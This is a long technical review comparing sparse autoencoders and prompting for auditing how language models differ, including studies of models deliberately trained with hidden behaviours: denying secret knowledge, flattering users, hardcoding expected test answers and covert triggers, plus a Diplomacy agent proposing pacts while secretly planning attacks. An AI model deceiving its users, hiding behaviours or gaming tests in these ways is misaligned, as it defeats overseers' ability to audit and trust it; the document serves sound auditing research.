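For both fine-tuned models, mean accuracy was above 87 per cent with either method. For Gemini, prompting averaged 63.4 per cent and the SAE 72.3 per cent. Chance is 50 per cent, so the SAE beat it by 22 points and prompting by 13, although Kempf and colleagues describe the methods as closely matched on this pair. The Gemini comparison is also the closest to a routine check of a new release, where differences are likely to be subtler than those from deliberate fine-tuning.

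The SAE may have done better on Gemini because its hypotheses were narrower. Both versions of Gemini often use headings, so it can be harder to tell which response has the clearer structure than which one contains a table. Kempf and colleagues note that accurate hypotheses tend to describe narrow behaviours that are easy to verify but occur less often.

They confirmed two of the Gemini differences without a judge. The share of responses with a Markdown table rose from 0.7 per cent in the stable version to 13.9 per cent in the preview, and the share with LaTeX equations rose from 5.2 to 11.1 per cent.

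### Equal accuracy with unequal survival

These accuracies cover only hypotheses that passed the acceptance check on the original 1,000 prompts. A method could produce many bad hypotheses and still have a high mean accuracy if the check filters them out.

The judge accepted a higher share of hypotheses from prompting than from SAEs on Qwen, and a much higher share on Gemma. Only 15 SAE hypotheses for Gemma remained in the final evaluation. If the SAE method produced the intended 40 and the judge rejected the other 25, its acceptance rate was $15/40$, or 37.5 per cent.

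To see how much this could matter, suppose that the 15 survivors have a mean accuracy of 87 per cent and that the 25 rejected hypotheses would have done no better than chance on new prompts. The mean accuracy of all 40 would then be

$$\frac{15 \times 0.87 + 25 \times 0.50}{40} \approx 0.64$$

If another method had the same accuracy among its survivors but an acceptance rate of 80 per cent, its mean would be $0.80 \times 0.87 + 0.20 \times 0.50 \approx 0.80$. Comparing only survivors would show no difference between the two methods, although one had proposed about three times as large a share of bad hypotheses.

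The difference in acceptance rate matters less to an analyst who always runs the first check, because she would end up with 15 SAE hypotheses about as reliable as those from prompting. It matters more if she reads the hypotheses without checking them, or if checking is expensive.

Comparing acceptance rates may also be somewhat unfair to the SAE. Requesting 40 hypotheses instead of ten probably brought in weaker candidates, just as the survival rate of HypotheSAEs fell when Movva and colleagues requested 100 hypotheses instead of 20. The prompting pipeline had no target number, and its 65 per cent rule removed clusters without a clear direction before judging. Comparing the ten strongest candidates from each method would show how much of the gap comes from these choices.

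### Behaviours and tokens

The methods differed most clearly in how abstract their hypotheses were. Kempf and colleagues had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok-4 rate each hypothesis from 1, for patterns in particular words or punctuation, to 5, for broad tendencies such as how a model handles uncertainty. Across the three pairs, mean ratings ranged from 3.8 to 4.3 for prompting and from 2.4 to 3.5 for the SAE. The ratings of the SAE's hypotheses also varied more, since some described behaviour and others punctuation.

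A higher rating does not mean a better hypothesis, as the instructions to the raters state. The two hypotheses about Gemini's tables have nearly the same accuracy and frequency, but their ratings are 3.0 and 1.33. A developer would find the one about tables easier to understand, but someone writing a script to count tables might prefer the one about pipes and hyphens.

Each method also found differences that the other missed:

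| Pair | Found only by prompting | Found only by the SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Much shorter responses; false information | Promotion of aggressive or rapid growth strategies, often in business and finance |
| Gemma | False information | Patterns in the position of the end-of-text marker |
| Gemini | None reported | More mathematical notation, which prompting noted only indirectly |

The SAE's failure to detect the difference in length is surprising, because the fine-tuned Qwen model's responses averaged 68 tokens, compared with 496 for the original. An SAE latent responds to what is happening at a particular token, so it may not represent the length of the whole response. Max-pooling adds to the problem because a longer response gives each latent more chances to fire. A latent that fired at random on one token in a thousand would be active in about 7 per cent of 68-token responses and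 39 per cent of 496-token ones, so a difference in length could produce many apparent differences in content. With Gemma, the SAE detected shorter answers, but only through the end-of-text marker.

Prompting found false information in the responses of both fine-tuned models, the kind of problem VibeCheck had missed in ChatGPT's answers. These hypotheses were only 71 and 72 per cent accurate, so they are weaker than the findings about length. They are still useful leads, because a developer would want to know if fine-tuning had made a model less truthful.

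Kempf and colleagues tried a third method that also works at the level of tokens. It looks for points in a response where the two models disagree about what should come next. The score at position $i$ is

$$\text{score}^{(i)} = \frac{\text{KL}^{(i)}}{H_1^{(i)} + H_2^{(i)}}$$

Here $\text{KL}^{(i)}$ measures how much the models' predictions differ, and $H_1^{(i)}$ and $H_2^{(i)}$ measure how uncertain each model is. Dividing by the uncertainty favours points where both models are confident but expect different tokens. The researchers then had each model continue the text 20 times from these points.

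The continuations differed mainly in formatting. At one point, all 20 from the Gemini preview put an equation between double dollar signs, and all 20 from the stable version used single ones. The method found no broader behaviours. This suggests that the SAE's hypotheses are narrow at least partly because they start from individual tokens, and that another token-based method would have a similar problem. Kempf and colleagues propose a hybrid in which an SAE detects the differences and a language model summarises them at a higher level. But Jiang and colleagues' method already ends with such a summary, so a hybrid would need to do more than reword the latents.

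The raters also scored how interesting each hypothesis would be if true. Mean scores for both methods were low to moderate, between 1.8 and 2.7 out of 5. On Qwen, the SAE averaged 2.71 and prompting 2.24. Wording may explain part of this gap. The SAE's hypothesis about harmful, oversimplified advice scored 4.33, while the plainer one from prompting scored 2.67.

### Why both methods missed the gender assumption

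The Gemma model was fine-tuned to assume its user is a woman, but neither method found this behaviour. Both instead found real side effects of the fine-tuning, such as shorter and more repetitive responses.

The fine-tuning had not failed, because the model makes the assumption when a prompt invites it. But few WildChat prompts do, and even on the 57 most suitable ones the rate was below 7 per cent. With one response per prompt, that would be about four responses or fewer from each model, too few for either method to detect.

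Kempf and colleagues also searched 19,855 WildChat prompts and found 513 that seemed especially likely to elicit the assumption. Even on these, the models did not differ significantly, and the original model made the assumption at least as often as the fine-tuned one. Judges were inconsistent about what counted as an assumption, which made a small difference harder to detect. But the behaviour was nearly absent, which is enough to explain why both methods failed.

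A survival rate covers only the hypotheses a method proposes, so it does not reflect misses like this. Partly for this reason, Kempf and colleagues caution against relying on either method alone for a safety audit.

One possible remedy is to let a language model write its own prompts. In Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* (2026), an agent sends prompts to the two models being compared, studies the responses and chooses what to ask next, for up to ten turns. The researchers instructed it to assume that the models are identical until it has strong evidence otherwise. They ran it 50 times for each pair of models, with a different starting prompt each time.

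The agent did not find Gemma's gender assumption either. It reported that the fine-tuned model wrote short, plain paragraphs and no longer mentioned being an AI when it responded to sensitive questions. The researchers spot-checked several of these findings, which seemed true. They think the agent missed the gender assumption because the model organism's side effects are more noticeable than its intended behaviour. The explanation is reasonable, but it would not help a developer looking for a hidden behaviour in a model with similar side effects.

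The agent did better in tests where the researchers added a hidden instruction to one of two otherwise identical models. For example, one model responded in French whenever a prompt had fewer than 30 words. The agent found that this model switched to French for English prompts of up to about 175 characters, which is nearly right. The agent was generally better at identifying how the behavior changed than which prompts triggered the change. When the researchers compared a model with itself, the agent rarely reported a difference. The researchers did not test an SAE, so these results show what prompting can do but not which method is better.

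### Finding side effects without an SAE

Pope and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on how often hypotheses from prompting survive on held-out data. Their pipeline looks for unexpected side effects of changing a model. It groups similar prompts into contexts and collects responses from the original and changed models. GPT-5 then reads 20 responses from each model in a context and writes one hypothesis about how the two sets differ. A cheaper model judges each hypothesis on new prompts from the same context, using the blinded scoring and significance test described earlier.

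They studied three changes. The first was *reasoning distillation*, which trains a model on step-by-step reasoning written by a stronger one. The second was editing ten facts stored in a model, and the third was an attempt to make a model forget Harry Potter. The prompts came from three collections: statements expressing various attitudes and traits, unfinished sentences from Wikipedia, and questions that invite common misconceptions. The table gives the number of hypotheses that passed, averaged over three runs.

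| Change to the model | Attitudes and traits (of 135) | Wikipedia sentences (of 50) | Misconceptions (of 15) | Share of all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 | 73% |
| Fact editing | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 | 46% |
| Forgetting Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 | 5% |

The survival rate ranges from 5 to 73 per cent for the same method. GPT-5 writes a hypothesis for every context, whether or not the models differ there, so the rate depends heavily on how much the change altered the model. In the Harry Potter case, none of the 135 hypotheses about attitudes and traits passed in any of the three runs. Pope and colleagues collected 400 judgements per hypothesis in that case, compared with 120 for reasoning distillation, so a lack of data does not explain the failures. The held-out test removed hypotheses that GPT-5 should not have proposed.

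Survival rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare, even if the tests are similar. The 73 per cent for reasoning distillation is close to the 75 per cent for HypotheSAEs on labelled datasets, but this is weak evidence of which method is better. A method will look more reliable when it compares two models that differ in many ways than when it compares two that are nearly the same.

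Some of the surviving hypotheses described effects that a standard test had missed. The ten factual edits hardly changed the model's tendency to agree or disagree with the statements about attitudes, but its longer responses often drifted into the politics of Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union. One edit had made Tirana, the capital of Albania, the answer to a question about where someone lived, so the drift was probably a side effect of the editing.

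Pope and colleagues also tested the pipeline on differences they had created themselves. They instructed one copy of a Gemini model to respond as a person with a particular trait, such as an interest in music, and gave the other copy no such instruction. They did this for 36 traits and looked for each one using prompts about the other 35. On average, 34.6 of the 35 hypotheses passed, but only 65 per cent of them named the trait. The rest usually described something related but less specific. In every run, at least one hypothesis named the trait.

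The hypotheses also tend to be long, because mentioning several differences makes it easier for the judge to tell the models apart. Pope and colleagues warn that some clauses of a passing hypothesis may be inaccurate. The SAE hypothesis about connecting words and harmful acts has the same problem, so the problem is not unique to SAEs.

Letting hypotheses repeat themes can also raise the survival rate. By default, the pipeline instructs GPT-5 to avoid themes that earlier hypotheses covered. In a test on the attitude prompts with a different judge, removing this instruction increased the number of passing hypotheses from 117 to 124 for reasoning distillation and from 9 to 18 for fact editing. The hypotheses also overlapped more in wording. Pope and colleagues kept the instruction because they preferred a more varied list to a higher rate.

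Generating and testing a hypothesis cost about nine cents on average, or roughly $18 for 200 hypotheses. At that price, an analyst can afford to have a language model propose many hypotheses and discard those that fail.

One experiment found no benefit from using interpretability tools at the testing stage. In *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, language-model agents read a transcript and judged whether a specific edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. Some agents could also use a tool that read the model's internal activations, such as an SAE, but none of these agents did better than one with only the transcript.

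## The case that sparse autoencoders add little to downstream tasks

If each latent represents one concept, latents should be useful in practice. A latent for dogs should make it easy to find texts about dogs, and raising its value inside a language model should make the model write about dogs. Researchers call these uses *downstream tasks*, to distinguish them from tests of the SAE itself, such as how well it reconstructs its input. In several large comparisons, simpler methods performed better on these tasks. Sceptics conclude that latents match concepts less closely than their labels suggest, which would also be a reason to doubt hypotheses based on them.

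### Detecting and steering known concepts

In 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it would give SAE research lower priority. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva et al., 2026) describes this as a response to two studies in which SAEs lost to simple baselines, a probing study and AxBench. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) also counts the team's own findings among the negative results on downstream tasks. The announcement shows how one leading group judged the field, but the two studies did not test hypothesis generation.

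*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE classifiers with simpler baselines on 113 yes-or-no probing tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline ran on the front page. Probing means training a small classifier on a model's hidden states to detect a property of the text. The SAE classifiers used only the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between positive and negative examples. The baselines were logistic regression on the hidden states and four other standard classifiers. For each task, the researchers used validation data to choose the best baseline, then chose again with the SAE classifiers included. Including them slightly lowered average test performance, although an SAE classifier was chosen on 14 of the 113 tasks. They also did not help on average when there were few training examples,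 when one class was rare or when some training labels were wrong, which are the conditions where a ready-made set of concepts might help most. When the test texts differed from the training texts, for example in language, SAE classifiers often did worse than logistic regression. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the researchers say that more ambitious work on SAEs is still reasonable, but that thinking so is different from believing current SAEs are great.

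*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) found that SAEs were not competitive at detecting concepts or at *steering*, which changes a model's hidden states to make it write about a chosen concept. It sampled 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma models. The concepts came from the labels of existing SAE latents, which should have helped the SAEs detect them. GPT-4o-mini wrote texts containing each concept, along with difficult counterexamples that used a related word in a different sense. One of the best detectors simply used the difference between the average hidden states of texts with and without the concept. For steering, a judge scored each response from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently, and a zero on any of these made the total zero. Asking the model to include the concept worked best, followed by fine-tuning. However,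 many of the other methods learned from labelled examples of each concept, which an SAE does not need.

Poor steering is weak evidence against a hypothesis about text, because the latent only has to recognise a property, not produce it. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs and found only a modest link between how well the latents could be labelled and how well they steered. The rank correlation was 0.298, which means the SAE with the better labels also steered better in about 65 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent by chance. When latents were chosen by their effect on the model's next-word predictions, steering improved by 53 per cent over the best earlier selection method, and the link with interpretability disappeared.

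Detection matters more, because a hypothesis is based on counts. If the latent for clarifying questions, for example, misses many of them or also activates on other sentences, those counts will be wrong.

### Whether latents match their labels

The usual evidence for a label is that a language model can use it to predict which new texts will activate the latent. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether an SAE could do well on this and other standard measures if part of it stayed random. In one version, they froze the random weights that determine when each latent activates. In another, they required the direction that each latent contributes to the reconstruction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. Two random directions in that model would usually have a similarity near zero. They trained the rest of each SAE normally, on hidden states from 500 million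 tokens.

| Measure | Fully trained SAEs | Partly random SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of the hidden states | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Predicting a latent's activity from its label | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with a few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

A good score for a label therefore doesn't show that the SAE has found a concept the reader model uses. This matters less for a hypothesis about text. If a partly random latent responds to requests for missing details, and its label describes them accurately, counting its activations will still show that Model A makes more of these requests.

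The results raise the question of whether these methods work because the whole SAE is trained. Movva and colleagues' SAE beat raw embedding dimensions and principal components, but they did not compare it with a partly random SAE, which would be a harder baseline. If a partly random SAE produced as many significant hypotheses, the advantage would come mainly from having many sparse candidates to choose from, rather than from the concepts a fully trained SAE learns.

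Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial data from 3,200 known features, with an average of about 20 per example. The most common feature appeared in about one example in 16, and the rarest in about one in 300,000. Four SAE designs each captured about 71 per cent of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. An SAE may therefore have no latent for a rare but serious behaviour, and the survival rate of its hypotheses would not reflect that gap.

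Label scores are also an uncertain guide to choosing an SAE. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited SAEBench, a standard collection of tests for SAEs. Scores on two of its measures, which test whether removing a few latents removes one concept without disturbing others, got worse as SAEs trained for longer. Taken literally, these scores would rank an untrained SAE above a trained one. Chanin also trained four similar kinds of SAE with three random seeds each. On many measures, including one version of the probing test, a different kind scored best with each seed.

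The label score was fairly stable when Chanin repeated it on the same SAE. A difference of more than 0.016 was unlikely to come from the evaluation's random seed, so the gap of 0.03 between fully trained and partly random SAEs is probably real, although Korznikov and colleagues ran this measure only once and on different SAEs. But a stable score can still measure the wrong thing. Chanin checked some of the measures against artificial data with known features, but could not check the label score this way because the data contained no natural language. An analyst deciding whether to trust a hypothesis will learn more from testing it on new texts than from the SAE's benchmark results.

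The most reliable measure in Chanin's audit was an expanded probing test based on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 tasks. This somewhat strengthens their negative result, though the audit examined how well the test compares SAEs with one another, not with other classifiers.

Another difficulty is that two SAEs may learn different latents. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on hidden states from 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and matched their latents one to one with those of an SAE trained on 500 million. For one SAE design, only 2 per cent of latents had a close match at 5 million tokens and 29 per cent at 50 million. Yet the SAEs trained on less data reconstructed the hidden states almost as well as the one trained on 500 million tokens, and often did about as well on other measures.

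More data may not remove the problem entirely. Ghosh and colleagues prove that, with enough data, an SAE trained on a random sample will learn the same latents as one trained on everything, but their proof assumes, among other things, that a single set of latents fits the data best. If several sets fit equally well, the data cannot determine which one an SAE learns. Earlier studies they summarise found that SAEs trained on the same data with different random seeds learn substantially different latents, although the latents as a whole cover similar information. The latents that vary between seeds also seem to carry little predictive information.

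Two analysts who train their own SAEs on the same texts could therefore get different lists of hypotheses. Both lists could be correct, since a hypothesis can pass on held-out data whichever latent suggested it. But a property's absence from one list is weak evidence that the texts don't differ in that way. This concern applies most directly to HypotheSAEs, which trains a new SAE for each dataset. Training a second SAE with another seed would show how many of the surviving hypotheses reappear. Users of the Goodfire SAE all share the same latents, so their lists may agree more often, but they will also all miss properties those latents don't capture. Prompting has a similar problem, because a language model can propose different hypotheses each time it runs.

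### Discovering unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues accept the negative results but argue that they don't count against using SAEs to generate hypotheses. They think SAEs are good at discovering unknown concepts, even if other methods are better at acting on known ones. Peng and co-author Movva also developed HypotheSAEs, so they are partly defending their own method.

They distinguish tasks where the researcher chooses the concept beforehand, such as detection ("does this text mention dogs?") and steering, from hypothesis generation, where the concept is the answer ("what makes people click on headlines?"). A familiar concept can count as unknown in this sense, since a researcher may know what surprise is without knowing that it predicts clicks. It is fair to say that the main probing and steering tests used concepts chosen beforehand. However, Kantamneni and colleagues also used SAEs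 to look for spurious correlations and poor-quality data, where part of the task is to find out what is wrong. SAEs looked promising at first, but simpler methods then gave similar results, so the negative evidence is not confined to known concepts.

Peng and colleagues give two reasons why SAEs would do worse when the concept is known. First, an SAE calculates its latents from the hidden states but cannot rebuild those states perfectly, so it loses some information. A classifier trained on labelled examples can avoid this loss by using the hidden states directly. Second, prompting steers models well because developers already train language models to follow instructions. Both explanations are plausible, but lost information is a problem for discovery too.

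The most important premise is that SAEs are better at listing candidates. An SAE provides a broad but searchable list of concepts, and Peng and colleagues argue that these concepts are also precise. Besides HypotheSAEs, they cite research that used a close relative of an SAE to study how a language model writes rhymes. The model wrote a couplet with lines ending in "grab it" and "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and for words rhyming with "it" were active before the model started the second line, which suggests that it had planned the ending, and further experiments supported this. A broader feature for all animals would have made the planning hard to see.

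The rhyming example shows that such features can reveal something unexpected inside a model. It does not show that they find differences between texts better than prompting does, because a method given only the finished couplet has no access to the planning. Comparisons on text have had mixed results. HypotheSAEs produced more significant hypotheses than an older prompting method, but Kempf and colleagues' pipeline did about as well as an SAE at comparing models.

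The last part of the argument is that a later test can catch a latent's mistakes. Once a hypothesis is stated in words, a judge can check the texts for the property directly, without the latent. A classifier's output gets no later test, so every mistake counts against it.

A latent can be a poor classifier and still lead to a good hypothesis. Suppose that 30 per cent of Model A's responses and 10 per cent of Model B's ask for missing details, and that the latent for this behaviour is active in only half of these responses and in no others. It would be active in 15 per cent of A's responses and 5 per cent of B's. This difference of 10 points is well above the three-point minimum that Jiang and colleagues use to select latents. An accurate judge would then find the full difference of 20 points.

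If the latent responded to only one case in ten, the difference would shrink to 2 points and the analyst would discard it before the judge saw anything. Although a later test can remove false hypotheses, it cannot recover true ones that the SAE missed.

Peng and colleagues show that poor results on detection do not rule out SAEs for hypothesis generation, but that does not show that SAEs propose better candidates than prompting does. A judge can remove bad suggestions from any other source of hypotheses, such as a prompted language model, a clustering method or a partly random SAE, just as it can from a fully trained SAE.

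### Finding hidden behaviours

Auditing studies test discovery more directly. Researchers train a model to have a secret or a hidden behaviour, then measure which tools help an investigator find it. *Black-box* tools use only the model's inputs and outputs, while *white-box* tools, including SAEs, also use its internal states.

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use information while denying that they had it. The secret was a word, a coded instruction or the user's gender. A smaller language model then tried to guess the secret. In most settings, descriptions of active latents led to better guesses than the prompt and response alone. Descriptions from the original models mostly did not help, which suggests that the SAEs detected something that fine-tuning had added.

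Black-box tools were more effective overall than white-box tools. Among the white-box tools, lists of individual words derived from the hidden states helped more than descriptions of latents. This may be partly because the secrets were specific, while the descriptions tended to be broader and varied in quality. The investigator also knew what kind of secret to look for. For gender, it only had to choose between two answers, which is closer to detecting a known concept than to open-ended discovery.

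The investigator in *AuditBench* has a more open task. The benchmark's 56 main models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or expressing scepticism about AI regulation. The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, which can talk to the model and use one additional tool. It ends by listing ten possible behaviours and succeeds if any is right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and tool. The table gives some of the results.

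| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Type | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Batches of plain text for the model to continue | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Batches of conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Batches of prompts with the start of the response supplied | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Conversations from an automated auditing program | Black-box | 30.9% |
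| Changing the hidden states to encourage honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

Each of the three most successful tools uses a second language model to write 20 or 100 varied inputs, then returns all the responses together. When the investigator had to apply the same techniques by itself, it did no better than with conversation alone. Much of the benefit therefore came from trying many different inputs.

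SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model in *AuditBench*. They did help in one case, with models that had learned to be sceptical of AI regulation from documents describing that scepticism. The investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts using conversation alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE, whose active latents included some about AI governance. But two of the batch tools succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts, and another white-box tool, which describes hidden states in words, succeeded in 14.

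Sometimes the SAE gave a useful clue that the investigator did not follow up. One set of models had learned to write programs that contained the expected test answers instead of solving the problem. The SAE results included a latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was close to the right subject. The investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding but never tested for cheating. A more capable investigator might have got more from the same latent. Even so, a latent's label often names only a subject, so the investigator still has to work out a hypothesis about what the model does.

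These results weaken the claim that SAEs are especially good at discovery, but they do not settle the question for model diffing. *AuditBench* uses the same Goodfire SAE as Jiang and colleagues, but its tool lists the most active latents for 50 fixed prompts, after filtering out those that seem incoherent or concern only syntax. It does not compare the altered model with the original or count latents across thousands of responses. A latent that is active in both models could therefore distract the investigator while revealing nothing about the hidden behaviour. The success rate also differs from a survival rate, because an investigator with one correct guess and nine wrong ones still counts as successful.

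*AuditBench* summarises other research suggesting that comparing models could make internal information more useful. In one study, a language-model agent compared a model's hidden states before and after fine-tuning. It identified the subject of the training data significantly more accurately than prompting baselines did. A similar tool that reported which latents became more or less active after fine-tuning would be a better test of SAEs for model diffing.

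## Whether hypotheses that pass automated tests help people

Most studies so far use a language model to test whether a hypothesis holds. But people read and use the hypotheses, and a statement that helps a language model sort texts may not help a person. Yan and colleagues examined this using transcripts of an agent learning to play Diplomacy. They tested hypotheses from single SAE latents, groups of latents and a prompting method, using LLM judges, expert ratings and a sorting task for volunteers. Nearly all the hypotheses from grouped latents passed the automated test, but volunteers tried 12 of them and sorted more accurately with only 7. The prompting hypotheses had the highest expert ratings and the worst results in both sorting tasks.

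### The game and the training run

Diplomacy is a seven-player board game set in Europe before the First World War. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for language models. A player wins by controlling 18 of the 34 supply centres. In each turn the players exchange messages, then all submit their orders at once, so a player can promise peace and attack in the same turn.

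Yan and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters to play the game, at a cost of about $30,000. Each of the 25 training batches had eight groups of 16 games. The training method compares each game's reward with the average for its group and makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in above-average games. The agent earned 1 point for each supply centre it gained, lost 1 for each it gave up, and earned 0.02 for each message it sent during movement phases. One training run improved the agent's play and another did not. The hypotheses are about how its behaviour changed during the successful run.

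### Where the hypotheses came from

The SAE comes from Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2*, a set of interpretability tools for Gemma models. It has about 262,000 latents and takes hidden states from a middle layer of Gemma 3 27B as input. The researchers ran it on 900 games, 36 from each batch, and counted only activations on the agent's own text. For each latent, they measured how closely its activity in a game followed the batch number. A language model then described the latents that changed most and rated from 1 to 5 how much each helped explain the agent's behaviour.

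Many single latents were too narrow to be informative, even with a correct label, so the researchers discarded latents rated below 3 and had a language model group the rest by theme. For example, the agent playing France increasingly wrote as if it were Napoleon, and the language model grouped four latents into a meta-feature for this habit. Two of the four, one for "empire" and one for royal titles, became sharply more active around batch 13.

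The prompting method, or *summariser*, used Gemini 2.5 Flash to summarise each transcript and then condense the 36 summaries from each batch into one. Claude Opus 4.5 read 50 batch summaries and proposed 14 hypotheses. The successful run had only 25 batches, and the researchers' blog post, *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent*, describes 1,800 transcripts from both runs, so the summariser probably covered the failed run too. Including the failed run could have made it harder to see what changed in the successful one.

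### Three tests and their results

The automated test is the sorting task described earlier, in which a judge decides which of two 250-token excerpts came later in training. Yan and colleagues used 50 pairs per hypothesis and pooled the answers of three judges from different companies before applying McNemar's test.

For the expert ratings, three developers who had built the training environment read 54 hypotheses without knowing their sources. They marked each as helpful or not, based on whether it helped them understand the change in behaviour and whether they wanted to explore it further. In the third test, 32 volunteers did the sorting task themselves. Each answered up to ten questions, first on five pairs without a hypothesis and then on the same pairs with one.

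| Source | Rated helpful by experts | Passed the automated test | Raised volunteers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-features | 85% | 26 of 29 | 7 of 12 |
| Single latents | 63% | 9 of 20 | Not tested |
| Summariser | 90% | 3 of 14 | 1 of 6 |

The experts only slightly preferred the summariser to meta-features. The gap of five percentage points is about two of the summariser's 42 ratings. In the automated test, the difference between single latents and the summariser could also be due to chance (Fisher's exact test gives a $p$-value of about 0.27), but meta-features beat both by much too wide a margin to be explained by chance.

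### How the volunteers did

Without a hypothesis, the volunteers were right 48 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing. The table shows some of the results with a hypothesis.

| Hypothesis about what changed during training | Source | Accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| More claims to territory, such as "my territory" and "your domain" | Meta-feature | 100% | +52 |
| More focus on attacking Germany | Summariser | 89% | +41 |
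| More imperial role-play | Meta-feature | 83% | +35 |
| More explicit exchanges of favours | Meta-feature | 46% | −2 |
| More willingness to take risks | Summariser | 22% | −26 |
| More use of foreign languages | Meta-feature | 20% | −28 |
| Less trouble submitting valid orders | Summariser | 0% | −48 |

Across all 18 hypotheses, the mean accuracy was 48.5 per cent, so on average the hypotheses made almost no difference. The mean was 57 per cent for meta-features and 32 per cent for the summariser.

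These figures come from very little data. The volunteers gave 277 answers, and about half of those were without a hypothesis, which leaves around eight answers per hypothesis. If every answer were a coin toss, accuracies based on eight answers would have a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points. The actual figure is 29, so chance alone probably does not explain the whole spread. But there were only five pairs for each hypothesis, and every change in the results is relative to the same 48 per cent baseline. A hypothesis with five easy pairs would look helpful even if it added nothing. (The blog post gives the number of volunteers as 25, but with a limit of ten answers each, 25 people could not have given 277.)

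An accuracy of zero is also strange, because guessing should be right about half the time. Volunteers were right 25, 20 and 0 per cent of the time on the three hypotheses about behaviours that became rarer. They may have chosen the excerpt that showed the behaviour as the later one, when the hypothesis implied that it was the earlier one. Two of the three came from the summariser, which had only six hypotheses in the study. Excluding all three, mean accuracy is 60 per cent for meta-features and 42 per cent for the summariser, so the gap shrinks but does not disappear.

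Passing the automated test did not reliably predict whether a hypothesis would help people. The hypothesis about imperial role-play raised the judges' accuracy by 46.8 points and the volunteers' by 35. The one about foreign languages raised the judges' accuracy by 34 points but lowered the volunteers' by 28. Yan and colleagues explain that several of the pairs for this hypothesis contained no foreign language. They also say they used the latents' activity to choose excerpts for the volunteers. If they did so here, the latents must sometimes be active when no foreign language is visible, which would be a fault in the label or the grouping. According to the blog post, people may also have struggled because the excerpts were few and short.

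Hypotheses can help people under better conditions. In *Literature Meets Data*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) had language models propose hypotheses from labelled examples and published research, without an SAE. They recruited 60 people to identify fake hotel reviews or AI-written stories, and gave some of them the three hypotheses whose removal had most reduced a language model's accuracy. The hypotheses raised people's accuracy by 7.44 per cent on the reviews and 14.19 per cent on the stories, both significant gains. An automated test can therefore pick out hypotheses that help people, at least when the clues are in the text being judged.

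### Helpful in an expert's opinion

The experts and the volunteers were answering different questions. A developer may reasonably want to investigate whether the agent is becoming more deceptive, even if nobody can detect this in a short excerpt. The summariser's high ratings show that its hypotheses were about things the developers cared about, but not that the hypotheses were true or that anyone could apply them.

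Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) found a similar gap between which explanations people liked and which helped them perform better. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, they asked people whether the fat content of a meal was above a certain percentage. A simulated AI gave a recommendation and explained it by either listing ingredients or showing similar meals. People trusted and preferred the lists, but they were better at noticing the AI's errors when they saw similar meals.

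Buçinca and colleagues also asked people only to predict the AI's answer, and in that version people preferred the similar meals. This is a reason for caution about the Diplomacy sorting task, which is also artificial. A developer would rarely need to work out which of two short excerpts came first, because the batch number is already recorded. She would be more likely to use a hypothesis to decide which games to read or what to change in the training environment, and Yan and colleagues did not test how well the hypotheses helped with those decisions.

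### Whether the automated test favours SAEs

A 250-token excerpt is about half a per cent of a typical transcript. Such short excerpts suit an SAE, whose latents respond to particular words and phrases, but the summariser's hypotheses often concern whole games. One is that the agent proposes pacts while secretly planning to attack the same powers. A judge would need to see both the proposal and the plan to recognise this, and they may be thousands of tokens apart.

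The choice of excerpts could also matter. For latents and meta-features, the researchers centred the excerpt that should show the behaviour on a point of strong activation. For the summariser, they centred it on a quotation that a language model had chosen as evidence for the hypothesis. Such a quotation may illustrate only part of a claim about strategy, whereas a latent's excerpt is the text its label was based on.

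Drawing both excerpts at random removes this difference. The table gives the average gain in the judges' accuracy, in percentage points.

| Source | One excerpt selected to show the behaviour | Both excerpts random |
|---|---|---|
| Latents | +8.0 | +7.0 |
| Summariser | +8.3 | +8.3 |

The summariser does slightly better in both columns, even though fewer of its hypotheses passed. Counting significant results can therefore make methods seem to differ in quality when their average benefit is the same. The researchers do not report results on random excerpts separately for meta-features, so it is unclear whether the meta-features' 90 per cent pass rate depends on the selected examples.

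Selecting an example helped surprisingly little. If a behaviour is rare, two random excerpts will usually both lack it, so the hypothesis should help little. Perhaps the hypotheses gave the judges a general idea of the agent's later style, such as a more forceful tone, which they could apply to almost any excerpt. For the summariser, the quotations were apparently no more informative than random text.

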